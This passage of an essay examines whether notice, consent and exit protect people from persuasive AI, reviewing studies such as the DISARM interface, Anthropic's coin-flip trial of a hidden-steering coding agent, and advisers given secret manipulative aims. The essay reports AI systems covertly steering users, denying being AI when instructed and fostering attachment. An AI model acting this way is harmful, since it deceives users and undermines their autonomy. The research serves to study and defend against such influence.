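In this case, though, the AI had been instructed to be truthful and was telling people what most economists think, so the warning made participants less likely to accept a correction. They were told that ChatGPT leaned one way in general, but this didn't let them judge whether this particular conversation was slanted. A vaguer warning, that AI systems have biases which developers try to correct, reduced persuasion less. So the warning that provoked the most resistance worked by appealing to party loyalty, and a dishonest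 company could use the same method to turn customers against an honest rival.

### Exposing the tactic

Smith and colleagues tested the most detailed notice, an interface called DISARM that points out manipulation during the conversation. They had 488 Americans ask an AI for advice on a subject they were unsure about. The AI had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief, using any of 17 manipulative tactics, including flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority. For example, if someone wanted help managing their money, the AI would nudge them towards high-risk decisions.

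About half of the participants used DISARM. After the AI's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and a small tag appeared under each reply that used one of the tactics. When they clicked on a tagged reply, they saw the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the tactic's name, how it might be affecting them and the hidden aim behind it.

People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the AI's goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78 percent. Users of DISARM also thought the AI was less ethical and its advice more biased.

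The interface did more to protect people's beliefs than to protect them in other ways. Confidence in those beliefs rose by about 11 points in both groups. DISARM users were less inclined than the others to act on the advice, but the difference was smaller than for trust. They did not push back in 40.5 percent of their messages, and they questioned the AI's motives in fewer than 5 percent. Participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment can't show whether they would otherwise have ended the conversation sooner. Smith and colleagues worry about a "protective honeypot", an interface that keeps people talking to a manipulative system by making it seem safe.

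DISARM would be hard to use outside the laboratory, mainly because it relied on the manipulator's cooperation. Before each reply, the AI wrote down its hidden aim and the tactic it was going to use, and the interface displayed them. The researchers also tried having a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, but its answers hardly agreed with those of two human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other. So DISARM shows what people can do when they have something close to the persuader's own plan. A company selling bonds has little reason to publish such a plan, and nobody can yet reconstruct it reliably from a transcript.

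The experiment also included no false alarms, because the tags appeared only on replies meant to manipulate. It therefore isn't clear whether people were judging the highlighted phrases or distrusting everything the chatbot said. Their ratings fell on every measure, including how capable the AI seemed, which suggests general distrust played some part. Tags on an honest adviser's replies might have put people off too, much as the party-bias warning did.

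### Where notices lose their effect

| What people learned | Effect on the AI's influence or the tailored message's advantage |
|---|---|
| An AI wrote the message | No significant change |
| The advertisement seems tailored to them | No meaningful change |
| The writing assistant is biased | No reduction |
| The chatbot favours the party they oppose | 28% less |
| The chatbot's persuasive intent and its instructions | About half |
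| Each tactic and the hidden aim behind it | 78% less |

The experiments measured different things, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but notice seems to help most when it reveals the persuader's goal and methods. Knowing only that a bias exists is not always enough, as the writing assistant experiment shows.

A notice can fail at several points, first because people may never receive it. Gausen and colleagues, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute, asked six text chatbots in 20 ways whether they were human or AI. With ordinary instructions, most of them almost always admitted to being AI. When the instructions gave the chatbot a character, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most models admitted it less than 50 percent of the time. When the instructions told the chatbot to hide that it was an AI, every model admitted it less than 1.5 percent of the time. None of these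 is a leading model now, but any customer-service department might write instructions that give a chatbot a character.

A notice on the screen avoids this problem only if the company displays it and people read it. Phone calls have no screen to show a notice on. Companies often put the notice in small type, and people stop noticing messages that appear every day.

Disbelief looks like a smaller problem. Most participants believed the authorship labels, and none of the 12 people who tried an early version of DISARM rejected its tags outright. But none of these experiments tested a persuader designed to talk people out of a warning. If a notice disclosed that a sales assistant earns a commission, the assistant could truthfully reply that the commission keeps the service free, and so make the notice part of its pitch.

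People who read and believe a notice may still be unable to use it. To correct for tailoring, a saver would need to know what the assistant would have said without it. Rahman and colleagues suggest showing an untailored version alongside the tailored one, which would at least let the saver compare the two. Knowledge of the subject may also give savers a basis for comparison. The more experienced investors in their study felt less influenced by the AI and moved somewhat less, though that second difference could have been chance.

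Finally, people may correct for an influence by the wrong amount. The receivers in Farina and colleagues' game made only about two-thirds of the correction they should have. Notices rarely include the size of the bias, so people have to guess how much to discount the advice. They may discount it too little and leave the persuader some of its advantage, or discount it too much and reject good advice.

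A notice can lose some of its effect at each step, and these losses multiply. Suppose a notice reaches 90 percent of users, 60 percent of those read it, 92 percent of those who read it believe it, half of those who believe it know what to do, and those people make two-thirds of the correction they should. The notice then removes only about 17 percent of the influence. The figures for belief and correction are close to experimental results, while the others are invented. Researchers make sure that nearly everyone in an experiment receives the notice, and usually that they read it, so the same notice would probably do less in an ordinary app.

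### What notice can still do

Notice works best when people can act on it without judging the persuasion. The parent who learns that a supposedly kidnapped child's voice is artificial can ring the child. The saver who learns about the commission can look up the rates on rival bonds in a few minutes, without judging the assistant's arguments. Such checks should work about as well against a superhuman persuader as against an ordinary one, as long as the persuader can't talk the person out of making them and isn't the one supplying the comparison.

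DISARM's kind of notice is less certain to work against more persuasive AI, because people have to keep resisting the AI's arguments after the warning. Smith and colleagues tested it on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of Google's lighter models, in a single session. Nobody has shown that it would work against a much stronger model, or after people have seen a hundred tags.

Defenders of notice can reply that it has purposes besides changing the user's mind. Gallegos and colleagues mention that labels may help people decide what to read, or limit the spread of AI-generated material. Notice also makes companies easier to hold to account. If a company has to state its commissions, a journalist or regulator can check whether the statement is true and whether the assistant recommends the bonds that pay the company most. One such check can protect thousands of customers who clicked past the notice,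 and it doesn't depend on how persuasive the assistant is to them.

This works only if outsiders can see what the customers saw. Carrella and colleagues point out that only the sender and the receiver see a microtargeted political message, so opponents can't challenge the promises in it. If an AI words a disclosure differently for each customer, outsiders can't challenge that either, unless the company keeps records they can inspect.

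A company facing a complaint may also try to shift responsibility to the saver by answering that it disclosed the commission. That answer is weak if the notice did not help the saver resist. Smith and colleagues argue that users should not have to defend themselves repeatedly against the same system, and that the system should change course when a user refuses something or asks for the other side. They also argue that ordinary participation in a conversation should not be treated as consent to persuasion. A record of the disclosure may count against the company, since it proves that the company knew about the conflict of interest when it sold the bond.

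## Can people notice the influence, judge it afterwards, or leave?

A notice comes before the influence, but once a conversation has started, people can still protect themselves by spotting the influence as it happens, judging it afterwards, or leaving. These checks are important for consent because someone who agreed too easily at the start could use them to correct the mistake. The most careful test of whether people can spot or judge influence studied professionals doing the kind of work they do for a living.

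### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) says people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. The paper behind that post, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested the assumption on 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention changed. The specialists worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. They had to recommend whether to roll the service out to every farm or discontinue it.

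Each analyst faced four judgement calls on the way to the recommendation, and a competent person could defend either option in each. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets them out:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost, or crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjusting for differences between farms, or comparing how they changed over time |
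| Which farms to cover | The full membership, or only farms enrolled in the service |
| How to weight the farms | By production, or equally |
| What to recommend | Discontinue the service, or roll it out |

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, never to falsify data, and to switch to the other option if the data clearly supported it. None of the analysts guessed that anyone had set the agent's preferences, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial.

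On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. Without the agent's influence, the figure would have been 50 percent, because the coin flip that picked the agent's option would have matched the analysts' own preference half the time. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the coin favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. So in at least about 72 percent of the decisions, the analyst would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way.

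Some of this was probably indifference. If two methods are equally defensible, accepting the one the agent has already argued for saves time. But indifference doesn't easily explain the behavior of analysts who had already made a choice. When the agent argued against their choice, they switched 60 percent of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed with them.

The agent had less effect when it argued directly for a final recommendation. Its support raised the share of analysts who made that recommendation by an estimated 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Analysts were an estimated 23 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy that contradicted their own figures when the agent favoured that policy, but this could also have been chance.

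However, the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 86 percent figure. But it makes sense that choosing how to measure and compare the farms would largely determine the answer.

A savings assistant could work in the same way. It might suggest comparing products by interest rate instead of flexibility, over five years instead of one, and without counting the penalty for early withdrawal. Each suggestion has some merit. A saver who accepts all three will conclude that the five-year bond is best, without the assistant having to recommend it.

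### Why so few analysts mentioned the agent

When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any of their answers, and 52 percent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI can't fully show how it influenced them.

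The 15 percent is easy to overinterpret, because people who justify a decision normally give their reasons, not where they heard them. An analyst persuaded by a colleague to use yield per hectare would probably repeat the argument without naming the colleague. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately, and all of them had seen the agent state its opinions on the screen. But they had no way of seeing that it would have argued just as readily for the other option. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were convinced or merely went along.

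The agent made the alternative harder to see because it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer it. In 39 percent of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In 77 percent, the agent gave its view before the analysts gave theirs. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. Once somebody has put forward a number or a proposal, later judgements tend to stay close to it.

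Experience did not reliably protect the analysts, though a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate benefit. An older experiment, described in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, found something similar. Researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The prices influenced the agents as much as the students, even though the agents had seven to nine years of experience on average. The students admitted they were influenced, but the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

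Expertise seems to help people catch mistakes. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) observed 20 professionals thinking aloud as they completed a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. The experts more often slowed down, broke the task into parts and checked what the agent had done. Such checking would not have helped much in the cooperative's case, because neither option was a mistake. A friend who works in finance might spot a false interest rate in the assistant's pitch but miss that the assistant had chosen a fair comparison because that comparison favoured the bond.

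The trial was limited to a single task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. They also instructed the agent to take sides, and an ordinary user's agent has no such instruction.

That last limit matters less than it might seem, because when the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs. Ordinary users may therefore also hear mainly one side, and the model's training would determine which. The coin flips made different agents favour different options, so the trial may also have hidden a problem that ordinary use would create. Two analysts who separately consult the same model could reach the same conclusion and take their agreement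 as confirmation.

The agent was also useful. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports that 55 percent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The analysts who worked without AI chose to do so, so they may have differed from the others in skill or effort, and the true benefit could be much smaller. But if much of the benefit is real, an analyst who switched the agent off to stay independent would make serious mistakes more often. Most people would reasonably keep using it, and so remain exposed to its opinions.

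### An adviser with a hidden aim

Anthropic's agent argued honestly for options that were all defensible, but *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested advisers whose aims conflicted with the user's interests. Its 233 participants each considered three hypothetical decisions, either financial, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. For every decision, the researchers designed one option to be the best and three to be worse. The worse purchases included a product that didn't exist and one that tied the buyer to a subscription.

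The researchers gave some participants a neutral adviser and others an adviser with a secret target. Under its instructions, the secret adviser earned 100 points if the participant ended up preferring a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad options and none for the best one. A third group's adviser had the same target and a list of psychological tactics. The advisers also had a profile of each participant's personality, and every conversation lasted at least ten turns.

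The journal *PNAS* published a revised version of the study in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that a hidden aim multiplied the odds of people preferring the worse option by roughly five to eight, a shift of up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and up to 20 in the emotional ones. The neutral adviser often helped people. In the financial decisions, its users switched to the best option about 32 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for users of the other advisers.

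The psychological tactics did not reliably make the adviser more effective, but they may have made it easier to catch. Some participants mentioned ulterior motives without being asked. In the financial decisions, 29 percent did so when the adviser used the tactics, compared with 13 percent with the simpler manipulative adviser and none with the neutral one. Each group had only about 39 people, so the gap between 13 and 29 percent is about six people and could be a fluke. If the gap is real, it would be a weakness for any interface that warns people by tagging manipulative tactics, as DISARM did, because a persuader could drop the tactics, leave little to tag, and lose hardly any influence.

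People can also fail to notice that they are doing badly when nobody is manipulating them. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes an experiment in which AI agents negotiated sales for people. People represented by Haiku, a weaker Claude model, got worse prices than those represented by the stronger Opus, but they rated their deals as about equally fair (4.06, compared with 4.05 for Opus users). Of the 28 people who used both models in different runs, 11 preferred their run with Haiku. Participants couldn't see what price the other model would have got for the same item, just as the analysts couldn't see the argument they would have heard if the coin had landed differently.

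### Defending choices they never made

The Swedish researchers Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) cast doubt on whether good reasons for a choice show that people made it themselves. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, they showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked people to explain their choice, but in a few cases used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected one instead.

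The participants detected no more than 26 percent of the swaps, even counting those who said afterwards that something had seemed odd. When they missed a swap, they mostly explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness. In a later supermarket experiment, they secretly switched jams and teas after shoppers had chosen their favourites, and the shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. In another experiment with faces, published in 2014, people who had been given the photograph they rejected became more likely to choose that face when they saw the same pair again.

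Johansson and Hall's participants were wrong about what they had chosen because the experimenter had tricked them, whereas the analysts mostly remembered their decisions correctly. Misremembering which stranger's face they liked also does people little harm, but a saver would surely notice if the bank sold them a different bond from the one they had picked.

People easily produce reasons for whatever they believe they chose, and that part of the finding applies here too. A rule that made savers write down why they wanted the bond might prompt a few of them to reconsider, but the assistant would already have given most of them a good answer. The bank would then have a file of thoughtful explanations, but it could not tell from them which savers would have wanted the bond without the assistant.

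### What later approval is worth

The analysts' trial is close to the randomised test of approval suggested earlier for the two bonds. The agent steered analysts towards opposite choices according to coin flips, and most followed it. Yet about half of them regarded the recommendation as mainly their own, and those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else. So an analyst's confidence was a poor guide to how much the agent had steered them.

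We can use Sabour and colleagues' results to estimate roughly how well a user's approval indicates that an adviser is neutral. In the financial decisions, 97.5 percent of the people with the neutral adviser called it helpful, as did 86.8 percent of those whose adviser had a hidden aim but no special tactics. If 100 people used each kind, about 184 of the 200 would call their adviser helpful, and 53 percent of those 184 would have the neutral one. The chance would be 50 percent without knowing anyone's opinion, so a user's finding an adviser helpful is almost no evidence that it was neutral. In the emotional decisions, the figure hardly differs from 50 percent.

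Complaints are much more informative than approval. About 16 of the 200 people would not call their adviser helpful, and 13 of those, or 84 percent, would have the manipulative one. The exact figure is unreliable because it comes from a handful of people and assumes that half of all advisers are manipulative. But complaints, like refusals, seem to stay informative even when approval no longer is. A few complaints about a savings assistant could be well worth investigating even if its satisfaction scores are high, since high scores would be only weak evidence that it is honest.

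In these experiments, the people who gave their approval did not know how the system had influenced them. The analysts had not heard about the coin flips, and Sabour and colleagues explained their study only at the end. The purchases were hypothetical, so nobody could judge a product by using it. A saver who has learned about the commission, looked up rival bonds and lived with the purchase for two years can judge it far better, although they may still be using standards that the assistant taught them. The experiments did not test this better-informed approval, so they are a poor reason to ignore it.

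The results also don't show that the influence was wrong wherever approval was uninformative. An analyst who would have been content with either measure of productivity lost little when the agent settled which one to use. When people approve of a choice, they may mean that they can stand behind it, or that they would have made it without the influence. The trial undermines approval only as evidence for the second claim. For many everyday choices, such as which of two similar films to watch, being able to stand behind the choice is probably enough.

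Had the cooperative been real, the expert's comfort with the recommendation would not have been enough. The cooperative asked for an expert's independent judgement and would have received a recommendation that depended heavily on coin flips. KIberblick reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues draw an uncomfortable conclusion for organisations, which treat a signature on a recommendation as evidence that someone judged it independently. A bank that points to a saver's signature relies on similar reasoning, but the signature is weaker evidence when the bank's own assistant supplied the saver's reasons.

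### Wanting to stay

Unlike noticing or judging the influence, leaving doesn't require people to understand how it works. In the British experiments on political persuasion, most of AI's effect on opinions had faded within months of a single conversation, so a user who stopped talking to a persuasive assistant might drift back towards their earlier views. But the assistant can also influence whether they want to stop.

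The UK's AI Security Institute and researchers at Oxford studied how such wants develop. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), they recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of an open model, Llama 3.1, by directly adjusting its internal activity, a method called steering. The warmest version joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the relationship. The coldest was formal and distant. Each participant talked to only one version, chosen at random.

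The researchers distinguished liking something from wanting more of it. The two usually go together, but in addiction, for example, people can crave something they no longer enjoy. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones on scales from 0 to 100:

| What participants reported | Average difference for relationship-seeking AI | Change over the month |
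|---|---|---|
| How engaging it was | 7.4 points higher | Its lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | No clear change in the difference |
| How far it seemed to understand them | 10.3 points higher | Fell for all versions, faster for the warmer ones |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher | Rose for all versions, faster for the warmer ones |

The warm versions made a strong first impression that wore off, but people grew sadder over time about the conversations ending. Participants who had talked to them were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to participants' mental or social health after four weeks.

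This weakens the right to withdraw, which protects people only if they use it when a product stops being good for them. Fading enjoyment is a natural reason to leave, but people may ignore it if they are also growing more attached to the product. The attachment makes leaving harder, as the bond's early-withdrawal penalty does, but the penalty appears in the contract. Nobody who agrees to use a friendly assistant is told how sad they will be to give it up, and the company can later make leaving harder still by making the assistant warmer.

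The results also count against relying on a trial period. A person who subscribes to a warm assistant after trying it once is judging it at its most appealing. A company that trains its models on users' immediate reactions could likewise make them warmer than users will like a month later. This may already be happening with general-purpose assistants. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was moderately so, and moderate warmth produced the most attachment in the trial.

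Growing attachment isn't bad in itself. In a good friendship or marriage, the early excitement fades while the attachment deepens, and people don't usually think this makes the couple less free. Kirk and colleagues reply that good relationships also bring a growing sense of being understood, but that sense declined in their trial. This is a fair answer, though the trial lasted only four weeks, which is a short time for that sense to develop.

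The more serious limit is that the trial measured how sad participants were and whether they wanted more AI companionship, but not whether they tried to leave. Someone who is sad at an ending might still have been able to end things themselves. The rise in sadness was also modest, at about two points a week across all versions, and most of it came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access. The extra rise for the warmer versions was smaller still. These results show that a month of short conversations can make people want to stay more, but not that many users are unable to leave.

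Users may confide in a savings assistant even though it is not a companion. Kirk and colleagues had some participants discuss emotional and personal topics with an AI while others discussed British policy. The first group relied on the AI more, including by acting on its advice, and the gap widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Someone who talks to an assistant about their debts every week may come to rely on it in a similar way. Easy cancellation would remove the practical obstacles to leaving, but it would not help a saver who is fond of the assistant, finds it useful and has never had a reason to suspect it.

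## Can consent be valid when the person cannot evaluate the influence?

A patient who agrees to heart surgery usually can't tell a good surgical plan from a bad one, yet hardly anyone thinks her consent is worthless. The argument against consent, notice and choice assumes that they keep out unwanted influence only if people can judge that influence reasonably well. Surgery suggests that this assumption is too strong, at least for consent.

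### Consenting to surgery

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several philosophers who think people can validly consent to things they understand poorly. Sreenivasan thinks it is enough for researchers to give people a real opportunity to decide with understanding. Miller and Wertheimer emphasise fair treatment, and Millum and Bromwich emphasise the absence of fraud. Keren and Lev suggest that consent is valid if patients know they understand little and withhold judgement accordingly.

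Heart patients can easily meet Keren and Lev's condition, because few leave a consultation thinking they understand bypass surgery. A saver who has talked to a persuasive assistant may not meet it, because false claims may make people feel as well informed as true ones do, as they did in the British experiments on political persuasion. Someone who feels well informed sees no reason to withhold judgement, so a good persuader can remove the modesty that would have made the consent valid.

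The patient can also rely on people who have assessed the surgeon for her. Examiners have tested his skill, and a regulator can stop him from practising. The company behind a savings assistant may have a licence to sell bonds, but the saver can't learn from the licence how the assistant argues. Examiners could test the assistant too, but their results might not apply for long, because the company can replace the model overnight. Two versions of GPT-4o from seven months apart differed noticeably in how persuasive they were.

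Liability gives surgeons another reason to be careful, since an injured patient can sue. Liability works less well for advice because the victim has to notice the harm first, and most people in Sabour and colleagues' experiment called even an adviser with a hidden aim helpful.

The surgeon and the patient also both want the patient to recover. Their interests don't match perfectly, because a surgeon who charges by the operation earns more by operating more. But a surgeon whose patients keep dying will soon attract fewer patients, whereas the company earns its commission even if the bond turns out badly for the saver. A company could fix this by paying its assistant's operators the same whatever the saver buys, or the law could require loyalty to the saver.

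Finally, the patient can get a second opinion. Suppose two surgeons, judging independently, would each wrongly recommend an operation to one in ten of the patients who don't need it. If these patients go ahead only when both surgeons agree, one in a hundred of them has a needless operation. A saver who asks another copy of the same model gains far less, because copies of a model tend to favour the same options, as the agent did in Anthropic's trial with the analysts. A human adviser or a competitor's model would be a better choice, if the saver thinks to ask.

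An AI persuader could therefore have all four supports, though a sales assistant might have none. But even with all four, persuasion would differ from surgery, because a surgeon works on the patient's body after she has agreed, while a persuader works on the judgement a person uses to agree. If a surgeon gave patients a drug that made them agreeable and then asked for their consent, his licence and insurance would not make that consent valid.

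The analogy still partly holds, because surgeons also persuade their patients and medicine has rules about how they may do it. It shows that people can validly consent to something they can't judge if they have good reason to trust someone who can. In the saver's case, the trusted person would have to vouch for the conversation as well as the bond.

### Consent as a waiver

The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill offer a different reply in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007). They argue that someone who consents sets aside, in a limited and specific way, some of the duties people owe each other, such as not cutting each other open. On this view, consent isn't a judgement on the merits at all.

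Lerner's 2008 review of the book describes the standard view, on which a doctor passes on all the relevant information and the patient reasons from it to a decision. Manson and O'Neill think this is impossible for patients, who often can't work out the costs and benefits of a treatment, and that it leaves doctors pretending to meet the standard. If consent is a waiver, how much a patient needs to understand depends on what she is waiving, so she needs to understand more to consent to open-heart surgery than to having her pulse taken.

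Boxing suggests that a person could validly consent to influence they can't evaluate. A boxer who enters the ring waives his claim not to be punched. His consent is valid even if his opponent is so much better that he can't see the punches coming, but it doesn't cover being hit with a chair. Similarly, a saver could consent to an assistant arguing for a bond, even if they couldn't match its arguments, and still keep every claim they hadn't waived, including the claim not to be lied to.

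But boxing also has referees and weight classes. The authorities don't let a heavyweight fight a flyweight, even if the flyweight consents, because they don't think a waiver is enough protection when one side is so much stronger.

Manson and O'Neill don't rely on the waiver alone either. They want patients to place their trust intelligently, which requires a working system of accountability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they hold that patients need not take in every risk beforehand, as long as they can easily get the information if they suspect abuse. This is a sensible way to shorten consent forms, but it protects only people who become suspicious. None of the 50 analysts guessed that anyone had set their agent's preferences, so a right to ask about those preferences would have helped them little.

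The encyclopedia also raises a difficulty for any view on which consent mainly prevents abuse. Suppose a doctor explains a serious risk honestly and clearly, and the patient still misunderstands it. Nobody has abused her, but most people think the doctor should try again. An assistant that follows a saver's every reply may be able to spot a misunderstanding sooner than a busy doctor would. If it notices that the saver thinks they can withdraw the money at any time, it seems wrong to keep selling, even if the contract clearly stated the five-year term.

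The waiver view also leaves open which claims people have against persuaders. Nobody needs permission to give another person a true and relevant reason. If the assistant does only that, the saver has nothing to waive, and asking for their consent is a courtesy. But the saver does have a claim against being manipulated, so if the assistant manipulates them, the company must get a waiver or stop. The role of consent therefore depends on what counts as manipulation.

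### Thirty-seven true facts

Suppose the company has disclosed its commission. In 15 minutes, the assistant gives the saver 37 facts about the bond, about as many checkable claims as the AI made per conversation in the British experiments. Every fact is true, relevant and in favour of the bond. The assistant leaves out a dozen equally relevant facts against the bond.

A defender of the assistant can argue that a good reason is still a good reason when a skilled speaker gives it. If a bank clerk may tell the saver that the bond pays 4 percent, an AI system may too, and it's hard to see why saying it well, or adding 36 more true statements, would make it wrong. Simon's distinction between persuasion and manipulation seems to support this. Persuaders give people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulators bypass that process by deceiving them.

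The saver has no time to examine 37 facts during the conversation, but could do so with a transcript and a week to read it, however skilled the assistant was. The transcript would not include the twelve missing facts, so the saver would have to find them elsewhere.

Philosophers' accounts of manipulation give different verdicts on this case.

| What manipulation is | Are the 37 facts manipulation? | What could change the answer |
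|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Probably not, because the saver knows this is a sales pitch | The company calls the assistant a neutral adviser |
| Bypassing or corrupting reason | Only if the sheer number of facts does the persuading | Evidence about why longer lists persuade people |
| Trickery | Only if someone tries to make the saver reason in a way they themselves think is faulty | What the designers intended |
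| Indifference to reasons | Yes, if the assistant chose the facts because they sell bonds | Training it to choose the facts that matter most to the saver |

Susser and colleagues describe manipulation as hidden influence, and in *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* they add that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in people's decision-making. Suppose a company discloses its commission but shows a saver only some of the facts. Those facts are in plain sight, but their selection is hidden if the saver has no idea that anything is missing. Because the company has disclosed its commission, an ordinary saver probably understands roughly what is going on, as a smoker does with the warning pictures on cigarette packets.

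Susser and colleagues' account is less useful for deciding which influences are dangerous. In Kalla's field experiment, one openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes about ten times as far as eight weeks of hidden persuasion. Susser and colleagues could fairly reply that an influence can be wrong without being powerful. But a ban on only hidden influence would have stopped the weaker method in that experiment and allowed the stronger one.

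The account also leaves out open manipulation, such as Barnhill's example of a blatant guilt trip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists other open tactics, including nagging and threatening to sulk.

El-Sayed and colleagues draw on a distinction between two ways of interfering with reason. A manipulator can bypass reason by influencing people outside their awareness, or counter it by provoking a feeling that conflicts with their considered judgement. The 37 facts seem to do neither. But suppose the list works because people take its length as a sign of a strong case. It would then be manipulation by El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, because the assistant would be exploiting a mental shortcut and probably making the saver's decision worse.

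If the saver does weigh the facts, the pitch could count as rational persuasion and still do harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded to feed a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to it. The saver could likewise reason soundly from 37 facts to a bad decision because nobody mentioned the withdrawal penalty. Nobody yet knows why longer lists are more persuasive, so we can't say whether the saver is weighing the facts.

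On the trickery account, manipulators try to make people violate norms of belief, desire or emotion that the manipulators themselves consider proper. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but rejects it. The account fits a human swindler well but is hard to apply to an AI system that may have no opinion about how savers ought to reason. The designers may have had no opinion either, if they only trained the assistant on sales.

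Michael Klenk's account suits such systems better. *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2020) argues that manipulation can be open and that what manipulators share is a kind of carelessness. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" because the first word made people think of lazy manipulators instead of cunning ones. On this view, manipulators are indifferent to whether their influence reveals good reasons to the other person. Klenk gives the example of someone who shares fake news to show which group they belong to. They needn't want anyone to believe something false, because truth plays no part in their choice of what to share.

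By this standard, two assistants could give the saver the same 37 facts, and only one of them might be manipulative. The honest assistant would have chosen the facts because they matter to someone in the saver's position, while the manipulative one would have chosen them because they help make the sale, and would have used irrelevant facts if those sold better. The saver can't see this difference in the text, but an investigator with access to the company might find it by examining what the company rewarded during training.

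Klenk's account may be too broad, however. Trial lawyers choose whatever true facts will win the case, and the elite debaters in the British experiments were competing for money. Most people don't think either group is doing wrong. But in a courtroom the other side's lawyer supplies the missing facts, and nobody does this for the saver. Indifference therefore seems more worrying when the listener hears only one side. It also matters more as the speaker becomes more skilled, because an indifferent clerk who argues badly will sell few bonds to people who don't want them.

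Even if the saver was manipulated, their consent would not automatically be invalid. In *Autonomy and Online Manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock argue that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces people's autonomy needs to test that claim. If they're right, the saver might have a fair complaint against the company and still have made a valid decision to buy the bond.

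One way to test an influence is to compare it with a better one. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes a benchmark built from four deliberative polls, in which a total of 2,460 people discussed policies under conditions designed to be balanced. Researchers then had more than 4,000 Americans discuss the same topics in a persuasion experiment, to compare AI's influence with the benchmark. The method assumes that the changes in the polls came mainly from good influences, such as new information and reflection. A similar test for savings would give one group of savers all 49 facts and plenty of time, and another group the assistant's 37. If both groups bought the bond equally often, the one-sided selection would probably have done little harm overall.

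### Binding yourself in advance

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast, block their own ears with wax and ignore him if he begs them to release him. He couldn't judge the song while listening to it, but his decision was sound because he made it beforehand. Before they talk to an AI assistant, savers could similarly tell their bank to hold any purchase above £1,000 for a week.

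A decision made in advance can escape the regress in which the assistant controls every request for permission. Ulysses decided before he heard the song, on the advice of Circe, who had nothing to gain from the Sirens' success. The crew who held him to his decision couldn't hear the song. Similarly, a saver must choose their instruction before the assistant has influenced them, someone other than the assistant must explain the options, and the assistant must be unable to influence whoever enforces the instruction.

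If the assistant proposes the limit, it can propose one that doesn't constrain it. If the saver can lift the limit by telling the assistant to, the assistant only has to persuade them once more. And someone who has used the assistant for five years may no longer be able to set a limit free of its influence, because it has already shaped what they think a sensible limit is.

Savers can also guard only against what they foresee. Ulysses knew he would pass the Sirens, but a saver who blocks all investment pitches may not think to block conversations about retirement, which could lead them to buy the same bond.

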